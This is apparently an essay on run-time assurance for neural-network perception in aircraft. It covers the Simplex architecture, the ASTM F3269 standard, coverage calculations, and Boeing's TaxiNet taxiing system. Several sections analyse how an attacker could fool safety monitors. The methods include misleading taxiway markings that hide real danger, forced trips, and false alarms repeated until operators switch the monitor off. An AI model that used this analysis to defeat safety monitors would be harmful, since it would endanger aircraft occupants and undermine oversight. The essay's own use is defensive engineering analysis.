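# Run-time assurance for machine-learned perception in aircraft, and how it holds up under attack

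## What run-time assurance is and what an attacker could want from it

Run-time assurance (RTA) is a method for using a component that nobody can fully verify in a system where a mistake can kill people. Engineers let the component do its job, check the state of the system while it operates, and replace the component's output when the check fails. For example, an aircraft might taxi using a neural network that estimates from each camera image how far the aircraft is from the centreline of the taxiway. The steering follows that estimate. A much smaller program, simple enough for engineers to verify, runs alongside the network and checks whether the aircraft is getting too close to the edge of the pavement. If it is, the program cuts the network off and applies the brakes.

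In this example, the network is the learned function, the small program is the monitor, and braking is the fallback. A switch from the learned function to the fallback is called a trip.

The unverified component can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

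### Why ordinary software assurance fails on a trained network

To get airborne software approved, developers document what it must do, trace every requirement to the code that implements it and every piece of code back to a requirement, and test the result. The worse the consequences of a failure, the more evidence they must provide. Level A is the most demanding level in the DO-178 family of standards.

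This trail breaks at its first step for a trained network, because nobody can write a requirement that defines "centreline" in terms of pixels and holds for wet concrete, low sun and worn paint. If somebody could, an ordinary program would do the job. The network is a modest amount of arithmetic code plus a very large set of weights learned in training, and no single weight can be traced to a requirement. One image runs nearly all of that code, so the usual measures of test coverage mean little. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) adds that formal verification scales badly to large networks and needs the same missing specification.

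Brute-force testing isn't a practical solution either. Commercial aviation counts a failure as "extremely improbable" at a probability of 10⁻⁹, which Hobbs and colleagues interpret as one in a billion flight hours. By a standard statistical rule, supporting that figure with 95% confidence takes about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to accumulate those hours. Even then, the result would apply only if future flights resembled the test flights, and an attacker tries to make them differ.

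### The Simplex architecture

The standard approach to run-time assurance, the Simplex architecture, was developed to make software upgrades safer. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories and defence systems that kept outdated software because an upgrade might bring the whole system down. Running three copies of a program and taking the majority output did not help, because if engineers upgraded one copy, the other two outvoted it, and if they upgraded two, a bug in the upgrade could control the output. Simplex let a new controller run the machinery while a trusted one stood ready to take over. In one demonstration, the developers invited the audience to insert bugs of their choice into software that was balancing an inverted pendulum, and the bugs could not make the control worse. *The simplex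 architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a chemical vapour deposition system of the kind that semiconductor factories use.

Lui Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" turned the upgrade technique into a general principle. In this design, an unverified controller normally drives the plant (the machine under control), while a simpler, less capable, verified controller stands by with its own command. A decision module checks the state of the plant, and a switch passes one of the two commands through. In RTA terms, the decision module is the monitor and the verified controller is the fallback. ASTM F3269, the industry standard for RTA in aircraft, builds on the same arrangement.

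*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter any item, then run a quick check that the output is in order. If the check fails or a timer runs out, the slow program sorts the list. The final answer is therefore correct no matter how bad the fast program is.

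Controlling a vehicle offers no such check, since nobody can tell at the time whether a given rudder command is the right one. Sha instead checks the state that the command would lead to. If that state is still within the margin that the simple controller can handle, the command is allowed, whether or not it is the right one. Sha's aviation example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is new and elaborate and whose secondary controller is based on control laws from the Boeing 747, by then more than 25 years in service. The normal controller should keep the aircraft inside the envelope that the secondary controller can manage.

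Run-time assurance is attractive for machine learning because its safety argument doesn't depend on what happens inside the unverified controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification therefore gets no harder as that controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it after each change. This matters a great deal for a network that its developers retrain every few months. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) used neural networks as the unverified controllers for a pendulum and a small rover, with the safety-critical software isolated from the networks on the same chip.

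### The recoverable set

A monitor is useless if it trips only when the aircraft reaches the danger. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) note in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that even checking whether the next state is safe is not enough, because physical systems have inertia and the correction may come too late.

An aircraft is taxiing at 10 metres per second towards a parked truck, and its brakes can slow it by 2 metres per second every second. Stopping from speed *v* with deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/2*a*, so the aircraft needs 25 metres. If it is still moving at 10 metres per second when it is 20 metres from the truck, it has not yet collided with anything, but braking can no longer prevent a collision. The recoverable set is the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the aircraft safe. Here the fallback is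 braking, so the set contains every combination of speed *v* and distance *d* with *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. Hobbs and colleagues use the term "safe set", while Yang, Islam and colleagues use "recoverable region" in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*.

The set of recoverable states depends on both the aircraft and its fallback. On a wet surface that halves the braking, the stopping distance doubles to 50 metres, so some states that were recoverable on a dry surface no longer are. Delay also shrinks the set. If the brakes take effect half a second after the monitor's measurement, the aircraft travels another 5 metres. Designers therefore place the trigger threshold, the limit at which the monitor hands over to the fallback, some way inside the set's boundary.

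The safety argument is that the aircraft starts in the recoverable set, the fallback keeps it there from any point in the set, and the monitor trips before any command can take it outside. The aircraft therefore stays safe indefinitely, whatever the learned function outputs. This argument depends on an accurate model of the aircraft's motion and on the monitor having the aircraft's true state.

Tripping too early is also a problem. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements as do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. In a 1995 study of what counted as interference, pilots dived at the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers used these runs to set a criterion of 1.5 seconds. If an automatic recovery began with less time than that to spare, an alert pilot would already have acted.

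### Guarding control and guarding perception

The early Simplex work took the monitor's information for granted. Sha and colleagues explicitly assume that the plant's states are observable. This is harmless for a pendulum, because a sensor on the pivot measures the angle whichever controller is in charge. It was nearly harmless for Auto GCAS, which uses the jet's navigation data and a stored terrain map. Both remain available to the monitor when the pilot blacks out and can no longer judge the situation.

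Perception is different because the learned function supplies the state that the monitor checks. Suppose the taxiing aircraft is 6 metres from the centreline, but the network estimates 1 metre. A monitor that compares this estimate with a 5-metre limit will not trigger, even though the aircraft is heading off the pavement. The comparison is correct, and the monitor's code may be flawless, but the guarantee in the safety argument depends on the true state, which the monitor does not have.

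So the monitor needs another way to measure the state, or at least to detect that the network's estimate is wrong. It might use a different sensor, or check the image or the network's internal signals for signs that the estimate is unreliable. This second method is likely to be cruder than the network or available only in some places, because if a simple, verified program could measure everything the network measures, equally well and in all conditions, there would be little reason to use the network. The safety case can't be stronger than this second method. Zheng and colleagues describe the underlying gap between safety requirements, which concern objects and distances, and the camera's output, which is pixels. They note that any uncertainty in translating pixels into objects and distances carries over into later reasoning.

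Engineers met this problem before neural networks became dominant in computer vision. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a laboratory fleet of small cars located by an external camera system. In 2004 the cars were colliding because the system sometimes misreported their locations. Crenshaw's Simplex version raised the share of correct reports to at least 99% in trials. It also attached a confidence to each location, and the cars stopped when their locations were too uncertain. Crenshaw compares this setup to an airliner, where a navigation system sends positions to an autopilot. The remedy helps when the system assigns low confidence to an unreliable location, but it does nothing about a wrong location reported with high confidence. It also lets anyone who can blur the camera's view stop the cars.

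Early security research on Simplex, such as *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012), defended against malicious code inside the controller, but not against a falsified scene shown to an uncompromised controller.

### Random errors and chosen ones

Much of safety engineering treats errors as random. If a network badly misjudges the aircraft's position in one image out of a thousand, independently each time, then three successive images will all be bad only once in a billion. A system that acts only on what three successive images agree on therefore looks very safe. But if someone finds a marking that shifts the network's estimate when it lies on the taxiway, the error appears in every image that contains the marking, and the one-in-a-thousand figure, though accurate, doesn't apply.

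An adversarial error is one that an attacker has chosen. Nesti and colleagues summarise research showing that changes to the input too small for people to notice can make a neural network produce a wrong output with very high confidence, and that patches or printed objects in the physical scene can do the same without any access to the computer. A monitor that trips only when the network's own confidence is low misses these high-confidence errors. Redundancy also gives less protection, because multiplying the failure rates of two sensors is valid only if they fail independently, and an attacker may be able to interfere with both.

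### What the attacker could want

An attacker may want a missed detection, in which the learned function makes an unsafe error and the monitor fails to catch it. Another aim is a forced trip, in which the attacker causes a switch to the fallback although the aircraft was safe. Designers already balance missed detections against unnecessary trips that occur without an attacker, and Hobbs and colleagues observe that the right balance depends on the machine. A lift should almost never fail to detect a person in its doorway, but it can sometimes fail to close its doors, because people can take the stairs. Against an attacker, the designer has to consider how large a deception each aim requires instead of balancing error rates.

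An invented example shows the role of the trigger threshold. The monitor measures cross-track error, the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline. The wheels leave the pavement at 8 metres, and a braking aircraft may drift one more metre before it stops, so 7 metres is the largest error from which it can reliably stop on the pavement. In normal taxiing the aircraft wanders by up to 1 metre. The monitor trips at a threshold *T* between 1 and 7 metres.

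Suppose the attacker can falsify the monitor's measurement, and the monitor's threshold is *T* metres. To hide an aircraft that is 7 metres off the line, they must shift the reading by more than 7 − *T* metres. To stop an aircraft that is 1 metre off, they must shift it by *T* − 1. With the threshold at 5 metres, hiding the danger takes a 2-metre shift and forcing a stop takes 4. If a cautious designer lowers the threshold to 2 metres, hiding takes 5 metres and forcing a stop takes only 1. The two shifts always add up to 6 metres, the distance between ordinary wandering and the last recoverable point, so moving the threshold makes one attack harder and the other easier. To make both harder, the designer has to widen that distance, with a quicker fallback or steadier steering, or find a measurement that is harder to falsify.

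An attacker who can reach only the camera can do less. If its own measurement is sound, the monitor will catch the aircraft before 7 metres, so the attacker cannot cause a missed detection. The attacker can still force a trip by misleading the network until the aircraft really drifts past the threshold. With a threshold of 2 metres, the monitor will then stop an aircraft that had 5 metres of recoverable taxiway left, even though every component has worked as its designers intended.

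A system can be proven safe and still be open to a forced trip, in which an attacker causes the decision module to take control away from the unverified controller. Mehmood and colleagues remark that safety alone is trivial to achieve, since a decision module could reject every new command. They therefore prove a separate property, transparency, which is what an attacker violates by forcing a trip. Under transparency, the unverified controller keeps control as long as its commands are recoverable and the other components perform ideally.

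The harm from a forced trip depends on the fallback and on how the system returns to normal. An unlatched design gives control back as soon as the triggering condition clears. A latched design holds the fallback until a release condition is met, perhaps a human decision, so a brief deception can have a lasting effect. A stop on an empty taxiway delays the aircraft by minutes, while a stop on a runway in use leaves it in the path of others. Repeated trips may do more damage than any single one. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. An attacker who can force enough trips may therefore get users to disable the monitor, and would then not need to hide a real danger from it.

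## The ASTM F3269 standard for aircraft

Committees of engineers from industry, universities and government agencies write ASTM International's technical standards, which companies adopt voluntarily. In F3269, one of these committees turned the Simplex arrangement into a set of components and numbered requirements that a developer can take to an aviation authority, which still decides whether to approve the aircraft.

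The committee presents run-time assurance as an alternative or complement to design-time assurance. In design-time assurance, the conventional way to make a safety case, developers show before the first flight that every component will work as intended.

### From the 2017 edition to the 2021 edition

The first edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), was nine pages long and covered only the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft. Collins Aerospace and Boeing built a camera-guided taxiing system to this edition. Industry and certification authorities commented on it, and a working group under George Wilber of Boeing began a revision.

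Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the group's reasoning in *ASTM F3269*, written in January 2021 while ASTM's members were still voting on the draft. One of their worries was that readers would think run-time assurance was only a way to certify flight controllers. The same arrangement can guard an engine controller, an actuator or a program that combines sensor readings. It can also enforce a limit on the whole aircraft without monitoring the unverified component. ALAADy, a German cargo drone project, used it as a geofence. If the drone crosses the boundary, the fallback ends the flight so that the drone does not fly over a populated area. The group therefore chose a deliberately vague term, "larger system", for whatever the designer wants to keep safe.

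ASTM approved the second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, in July 2021 and published it that November. It is more than twice as long as the first, and its title no longer mentions unmanned aircraft. The committee still intended it mainly for unmanned aircraft, but the standard also allows for use on piloted aircraft and ground systems.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), a marked-up comparison of the two editions, shows what changed. In the 2017 edition, a "complex function", ASTM's term for the unverified component, was software whose effect on the aircraft is hard to predict. The 2021 edition defines it as any hardware or software that has not been through accepted aviation assurance practices, so even a simple car part with a long service history counts if it has no aviation paperwork. The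 second edition also added a procedure for working out where the system can operate safely and an arrangement for several monitors. It lets developers upgrade the complex function after the first certification with as little recertification as possible, which was the purpose of Simplex in the 1990s.

The 2021 edition of F3269 dropped some of the advice in the 2017 edition. In 2017 ASTM told designers to keep the fallback's commands as simple as practicable. The main body of the 2021 edition requires a fallback to be assured, meaning that it is backed by enough evidence of acceptable rigour, but doesn't require it to be simple. In 2017 ASTM also warned that false or nuisance triggers undermine users' confidence, and suggested that repeated trips in one mission may point to a badly performing complex function. The 2021 edition replaced both points with a recommendation about the false alarm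 rate.

The 2021 edition still appears to be the latest. In March 2026, ASTM's *Subcommittee F38.01 on Airworthiness* page listed it as active and showed no proposed revision for it, though it showed proposed revisions for eight of the subcommittee's sixteen other active standards.

### The four assured components

An F3269 system consists of the complex function and four assured components: an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and at least one recovery function, which is ASTM's term for the fallback. The input manager is the main addition to the Simplex diagram. The other assured components may use only assured data, and much of the data on an aircraft is not assured, so the input manager sits between them and the data sources.

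The input manager's first function is data conditioning. It checks that each unassured value has the right form and lies in the right range, and it drops, limits or marks any value that fails. For example, a voltage has to stay within its limits, a message has to follow its protocol, and a numeric field has to contain a number.

The input manager's second job is to check all data for dynamic consistency, which ASTM defines as using known models of behaviour to test whether independently measured variables agree. The standard's examples are simpler than this definition suggests. One is checking that a magnetometer reading falls between 0 and 360 degrees, since its 32-bit output can hold billions of values. Others are checks for communication faults, such as a wrong parity bit or a late message. The input manager may also use voting among redundant sensors, or combine data from several poor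 sensors into a better estimate.

For a camera, the definition is much stricter than the examples. If the taxiing aircraft moves at 10 metres per second and an independent sensor shows that it points along the taxiway to within 2 degrees, it can drift sideways at no more than about 0.35 metres per second. If the network's estimate of the cross-track error jumps by 3 metres in half a second, a check that follows the definition will reject it. A range check won't, because both values are plausible. Even the stronger check only limits how fast an error can grow. An error growing at 0.3 metres per second is consistent with the heading sensor's reading and reaches 6 metres after 20 seconds.

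The input manager also has to attach quality figures, such as accuracy and latency, to everything it passes on. A manufacturer can supply the accuracy of a magnetometer, but for a network that reads images, the obvious candidate is the network's own confidence. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for mission-critical engineering, notes that such uncertainty estimates degrade when the data shift away from what the model was trained on, which is when an independent check matters most.

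The safety monitor receives data from the input manager and selects exactly one source of output at any time. It may monitor the complex function's output, the switch's output, the behaviour of the larger system, or any combination of these. Nagarajan and colleagues report that the working group was still discussing one connection in the draft diagram. This connection sent the complex function's output directly to the monitor, so an assured component was using unassured data. In the published edition, the monitor receives this output through the input manager.

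A monitor may consist of several smaller monitors, each suited to different conditions. An arbitrator settles conflicts between them, for example by preferring the fallback with the least risky outcome. ASTM says the monitors "may" use dissimilar methods and inputs, which makes dissimilarity optional, since the standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Yet dissimilarity provides most of the protection a second monitor adds against an attacker, because two monitors that depend on the same camera can fail together. *GURU* cites similar experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the dominant concern is software faults shared by identical copies and the established defence is to use diverse designs.

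The switch does very little. It obeys only the monitor, and it passes on one source at all times.

A recovery function may accept only assured data. It must have an output ready when the monitor selects it, and it must keep the system within its bounds. The standard recommends, but does not require, that the function notify the monitor if it cannot do this.

How much evidence this needs depends on the job the complex function does. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, if that job would ordinarily require level A software, the components that guard the complex function must reach level A. The network itself may have no level at all, but ASTM recommends against using run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

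### Bounds, threshold and four scenarios

The predefined bounds are the limits within which the larger system is acceptably safe. Crossing them counts as a failure of the whole run-time assurance system, even if every component worked as designed. The safety monitor trigger threshold lies inside the bounds. The system is in the nominal region below the threshold and in the recovery region between the threshold and the bounds.

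For the taxiing aircraft, the bound might be a cross-track error of 8 metres, where the wheels leave the pavement, and the threshold 5 metres. ASTM describes four things that can happen, all of which start with the complex function in control:

- **No trip.** The aircraft wanders by a metre or so, never reaches 5 metres, and the network keeps control throughout.
- **Trip and return.** The aircraft passes 5 metres and a fallback brings it back towards the centreline. The monitor then hands control back to the network. A fallback that only brakes cannot do this, so the aircraft needs one that can steer by some other sensor.
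- **Trip and stay.** The aircraft passes 5 metres, brakes and stops at 6. It remains in the recovery region with the fallback in charge, which is safe but leaves it standing on the taxiway.
- **Failure.** The aircraft passes 5 metres, brakes on ice and slides past 8.

Both limits may change during operation. On a wet taxiway, the threshold could move inwards to allow for a longer stopping distance. The monitor then has to recompute the threshold continually, and the designer may need to add a margin because the result may be imprecise.

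ASTM mostly defines these scenarios by where the system's output lies relative to the threshold. This works well when the output is a command or a measured state, but badly when it is itself a perception. For example, a network might estimate that the aircraft is 1 metre off the centreline when it is actually 6 metres off. If the monitor watches only this estimate, the system counts as being in the first scenario. Such a design would violate the requirement that the monitor detect behaviour that will take the larger system out of its safe state. But the standard permits monitoring only the complex function's output, so the designer has to notice that this is not enough for a perception function.

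### Coverage, with a drone as the example

A monitor that works only in daylight gives no protection at night, and a fallback that works only at low speed gives none at high speed. The designer therefore has to compute the coverage of the system, which is the set of operating conditions in which both a working monitor and a working fallback exist. For each recovery function *i*, let D_RF*i* be the set of conditions in which developers can show at design time that it keeps the system safe. For each monitor *j*, let D_M*j* be the set in which they can show that it detects misbehaviour. Then

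D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

At least one monitor and at least one fallback must work at every point in the covered set. The designer must compute this set and ensure that the system operates only inside it. Where the set leaves gaps in the intended operation, Nagarajan and colleagues propose either developing another monitor or fallback, or forbidding operation there.

Consider an invented delivery drone that uses a learned function to avoid obstacles. Its owner wants to fly it at up to 20 metres per second, in any visibility from zero to 5 kilometres. A camera-based monitor works when visibility is at least 1 kilometre. A short-range radar monitor works in any visibility, but it sees obstacles so late that it is useful only up to 5 metres per second. The fallback is to brake and hover, which works up to 15 metres per second. If we draw speed on one axis and visibility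 on the other, the owner's intended operation is a rectangle, and the covered part of it depends on the equipment:

| Monitors | Fallbacks | Covered conditions | Share of the rectangle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera and radar | Braking | Up to 15 m/s in at least 1 km visibility; up to 5 m/s in less | 65% |
| Camera only | Braking | Up to 15 m/s in at least 1 km visibility | 60% |
| Radar only | Braking | Up to 5 m/s in any visibility | 25% |
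| Camera and radar | Braking, plus a climb that works from 10 to 20 m/s | Any speed in at least 1 km visibility; up to 5 m/s in less | 85% |

These shares are of the diagram's area, not of flying time. A drone in a foggy valley may spend most of its flying time in the small strip that only the radar covers.

Suppose the drone has both monitors and is flying at 12 metres per second when it enters fog and visibility falls to 500 metres. The brakes would still work, but neither monitor can be relied on to trigger them, so the guarantee no longer holds even though nothing on board has broken. To satisfy the standard, the drone must slow to 5 metres per second before visibility falls that low. It therefore also needs an assured measurement of visibility to detect when it is nearing the limit of the monitors' coverage.

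The designer also has to apply the formula separately to each kind of misbehaviour. A geofence monitor tracks the drone's position in any weather and at any speed, so it could be mistakenly counted as covering the whole rectangle. Adding it to the union would then hide the gap in obstacle detection.

The same calculation can be used to estimate the effect of an attack. If an attacker can deceive the camera monitor about one kind of error, that monitor no longer belongs in the union for those errors, and coverage falls from 65% to 25%. An attacker who can lower the visibility that the drone measures can force it to slow to 5 metres per second without deceiving any monitor, because the drone's own rules require it to slow down when visibility is low.

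### The F-16's ground collision system

The first worked example in the standard's appendices is a ground collision avoidance system like the one that saved the unconscious student pilot over Arizona. ASTM says the US Air Force has fielded an automatic version on its F-16s, and that developers have adapted the idea for light aircraft and both small and large drones.

In this example the complex function is the pilot. ASTM concedes in a footnote that a pilot's licence is a form of evidence, but says that human performance includes failure modes the licence does not fully address. The system leaves the pilot in control until impact with the ground is imminent, gives control to an autopilot for the recovery, and returns it to the pilot once the aircraft's direction of travel is clear of nearby terrain.

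The 2017 edition has the clearest breakdown of the time a recovery takes. The input delay covers the sensors and the input manager, and the decision delay covers the monitor and the switch. A further delay passes before the recovery function begins to move the aircraft, and the manoeuvre then needs time to take effect. The threshold has to allow for the total of these times, and the designer may add a buffer.

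As an example with invented figures, suppose a jet descends at 900 feet per second, much as the one over Arizona did. If the delays before the manoeuvre total half a second, the jet loses 450 feet before it begins to respond. If it then loses another 3,000 feet while rolling level and pulling up, the monitor must trip at least 3,450 feet above the lowest acceptable height.

The limit on unwanted activations keeps the threshold from being set too high. The F-16's developers allowed 1.5 seconds between an automatic recovery and the last moment at which it would still work, and at this rate of descent the aircraft loses 1,350 feet in that time. The monitor should therefore trip between 3,450 and 4,800 feet, and the combined errors in the measured altitude, the stored terrain map and the predicted pull-up have to fit within that band. A slower fallback raises the whole band. Poorer sensors use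 up more of it, and if they are poor enough, no threshold can be safe and also meet the limit on unwanted activations.

The system returns control once the aircraft is clear of the ground, even if the pilot is still unconscious, so it must be ready to trip again. This is tolerable for a blackout, which usually passes. It works less well for a deceived network, which will keep making the same error for as long as the deceptive object stays in view. The system could trip, return control, and trip again. The 2021 edition does recommend against frequent switching, or "chattering", and recovery functions need not always hand back control. In 2017, ASTM distinguished temporary recovery functions from terminal ones, which keep control until the flight ends.

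### The standard under attack

No requirement in the main body of the 2021 edition mentions an attacker, and the word "security" appears there only once, in the list of keywords. This is unsurprising in a standard about unverified components, and a designer could still use the architecture as part of a defence. But several of the standard's provisions have different implications when an attacker chooses the errors.

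ASTM's examples for consistency checks concern invalid or corrupted data, such as out-of-range values, broken messages and late arrivals. But a camera that photographs a misleading marking on a taxiway produces a valid image, which arrives on time and with correct parity. Only a check against an independent measurement, as in ASTM's definition, might expose the error. When such a check rejects the network's estimate, the likely result is a trip, so a stronger check against missed detections also gives an attacker another way to force a trip.

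F3269 treats false alarms less strictly than missed detections throughout. The designer "shall" define bounds and a threshold, make the monitor detect behaviour that leads out of the safe state, and keep the output within its bounds. But the designer only "should" choose a threshold with an acceptable false alarm rate, write that rate into the specification, and prevent chattering. The mandatory requirements therefore allow a threshold so tight that the learned function is hardly ever in control. F3269 has no mandatory counterpart to Mehmood and colleagues' transparency property, which limits when a monitor may take control away.

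A stricter verb would not be enough, because a rate is the wrong measure for an attack that concentrates false trips in one place and time. A fleet that makes a million landings a year with one false trip in every 10,000 has 100 false trips a year, spread across the world. If an attacker near one airport forces 20 go-arounds there in an afternoon, the yearly rate rises from 1.0 to 1.2 per 10,000, which an engineer might put down to bad weather. But the controllers at that airport have to find a new place in the queue for each of the 20 aircraft, and each aircraft needs enough fuel to wait for it. To set a useful limit against an attacker, the specification would have to state how many trips the airport or the operator can absorb in a short time, or how large a deception it should take to cause one.

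According to the 2017 advice, repeated trips may mean that the complex function is performing improperly. After an attack, an engineer who follows this advice might retrain a network or loosen a threshold, even though an object on the ground caused the trips.

ASTM allows designs in which a person serves as the recovery function. But a recovery function is by definition assured, and in the ground collision example the pilot is the component that lacks assurance. A pilot who is dangerous as the only safeguard may still be a good backup to a machine, but a designer would have to argue for that rather than assume it. Two of the examples that Nagarajan and colleagues describe have a person in this role. In one, a pilot backs up a machine-learning autopilot, but only after an automatic recovery function. In the other, a safety pilot was the catch-all fallback for an experimental aircraft whose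 controller learned in flight.

The 2017 edition counts human response time as part of the recovery time, and the response can take up most of the margin. If the pilot of an aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second takes 3 seconds to notice the disconnect, understand it and brake, the aircraft covers 30 metres before it begins to slow, more than the 25 metres it then needs to stop. A person who was looking at a checklist would also find it much harder than a brake controller to meet the requirement that a recovery function have its output ready at the moment of selection.

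### Guidance from regulators and other standards bodies

F3269 is a design practice, not a regulation. In 2021 ASTM wrote that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions. As of late 2026 there is a good deal of guidance on machine learning in aviation, but most of it is in draft, and little of it covers run-time monitors or attackers in detail.

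The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest. In March 2024 it published Issue 02 of a concept paper on machine learning, with guidance for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. In June 2026 it released a proposed Issue 03 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new issue extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent, and to more techniques, such as reinforcement learning. The concept papers are only guidance, but EASA began making rules in November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 to add this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

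In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still listed Issue 03 and the 2025 notice as proposals. The agency suggests questions that an authority might ask an applicant, including how the applicant will detect and manage cyber threats, data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment. This kind of monitoring tracks a system in service and may take weeks, whereas a run-time monitor has to act within a second or so. On the human fallback, EASA holds that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations.

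SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aerospace standards, are preparing a joint process standard for machine learning, ARP6983 / ED-324. It concerns how developers gather data, train a model and verify the result, so it belongs to design-time assurance. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides from a meeting with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), limits the first issue to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment. Developers may not use it where a failure would require a level higher than C, which is two steps below level A. The first issue also excludes information security and human factors.

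The committee's view of safety also fits random errors much better than errors an attacker causes deliberately. According to the slides, "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A model passes if it is right often enough on representative data, but an attacker's images are deliberately unrepresentative.

The level C ceiling makes run-time assurance more attractive, at least in principle. A developer who wants a network to guide a landing, where a failure could be catastrophic, cannot rely on the first issue of ARP6983 / ED-324 for the network. Under F3269, the developer would instead provide the level A evidence for the monitor and the fallback. Almost the whole safety case would depend on whether the monitor can catch the network's errors, including those an attacker chose.

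The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first SAE ballot and was aiming to publish in June 2026, but in October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The page also listed a draft report on information security concerns for AI in aviation, with the same target date. The committee had approved a subgroup for that subject only in July 2025.

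The FAA published the first version of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024, and *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026), a paper on predicting the life of jet engines, still cites that version in November 2026. The agency's engineers have been more directly involved in F3269. Mike Vukas, an FAA software specialist, contributed the standard's example of a machine-learning autopilot and co-authored Nagarajan and colleagues' account. Their participation does not mean that the FAA has approved any particular design.

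### Whether aircraft security rules cover an altered scene

Aviation has its own security standards. The main process standard is DO-326, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-202, and a companion, DO-356A / ED-203A, describes methods. DO-326B has replaced DO-326A. Papageorgiou (2026), in *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published*, reports that EUROCAE has issued answers to common industry questions about applying both documents.

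This family of standards addresses the threat of intentional unauthorised electronic interaction, which roughly means gaining access to an aircraft's information or electronic interfaces, or tampering with them. Malicious software in an avionics computer is a clear example. The A edition's definition excludes physical attacks and jamming.

A misleading marking on a taxiway most likely falls outside these standards, because it is a physical object and whoever put it there never touched the aircraft's electronics. One could argue that the standards do cover it, since the marking exists to feed false information into an aircraft system. The question would be worth settling in writing, because a security team that reads the definition narrowly will leave the marking to the safety team. The safety team, working from F3269 and a false alarm rate, may treat it as another rare, random error. EUROCAE's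 planned report on information security for AI would be a natural place to assign responsibility for such markings.

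## The Collins and Boeing demonstration of camera-guided taxiing

Collins Aerospace and Boeing built a taxiing system to the 2017 edition of F3269, with four monitors around a neural network that reads camera images. Both companies were working in Assured Autonomy, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to Collins's project page, the team started from Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, and Collins worked with Stanford University, the University of Minnesota and the Kestrel Institute. Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2020) described the system in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems*.

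### TaxiNet

TaxiNet is Boeing's experimental system for following the centreline of a runway. A neural network takes each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates the cross-track error and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A hand-coded controller turns these estimates into a steering angle. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a very similar system from an industrial partner. That system's network takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels and has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters.

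Boeing required TaxiNet to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested an early version in a flight simulator for *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). They varied the weather and the time of day, and started the aircraft up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off its direction. A run succeeded if the aircraft came within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stayed there until the run ended at 30 seconds. Of more than 4,000 runs, 55.2% succeeded, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway.

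The network caused these failures. When the testers gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate, the failing cases all succeeded. The network did badly in dim early-morning light, on clear afternoons when the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture, and at an intersection where another runway hid the markings. Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to 82%, and a training set with extra emphasis on the intersection raised it to 86%. But when the testers trained the 82% network further with added intersection images, its success rate fell to 73%.

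*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) maps the starting positions from which a TaxiNet network steers the aircraft off the runway. Because the camera is on the right wing, its view of the two sides of the centreline is unequal, and the network's error is unusually large for some combinations of position and heading.

### The four monitors

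*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) gives the design two goals, which are to keep the aircraft on the pavement and to avoid unnecessary stops on the runway. Cofer, who led the Collins work, also raises a doubt about the whole approach, namely whether engineers can define monitors and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. Three of the four monitors address this doubt by using conventional algorithms to estimate the cross-track error without the network.

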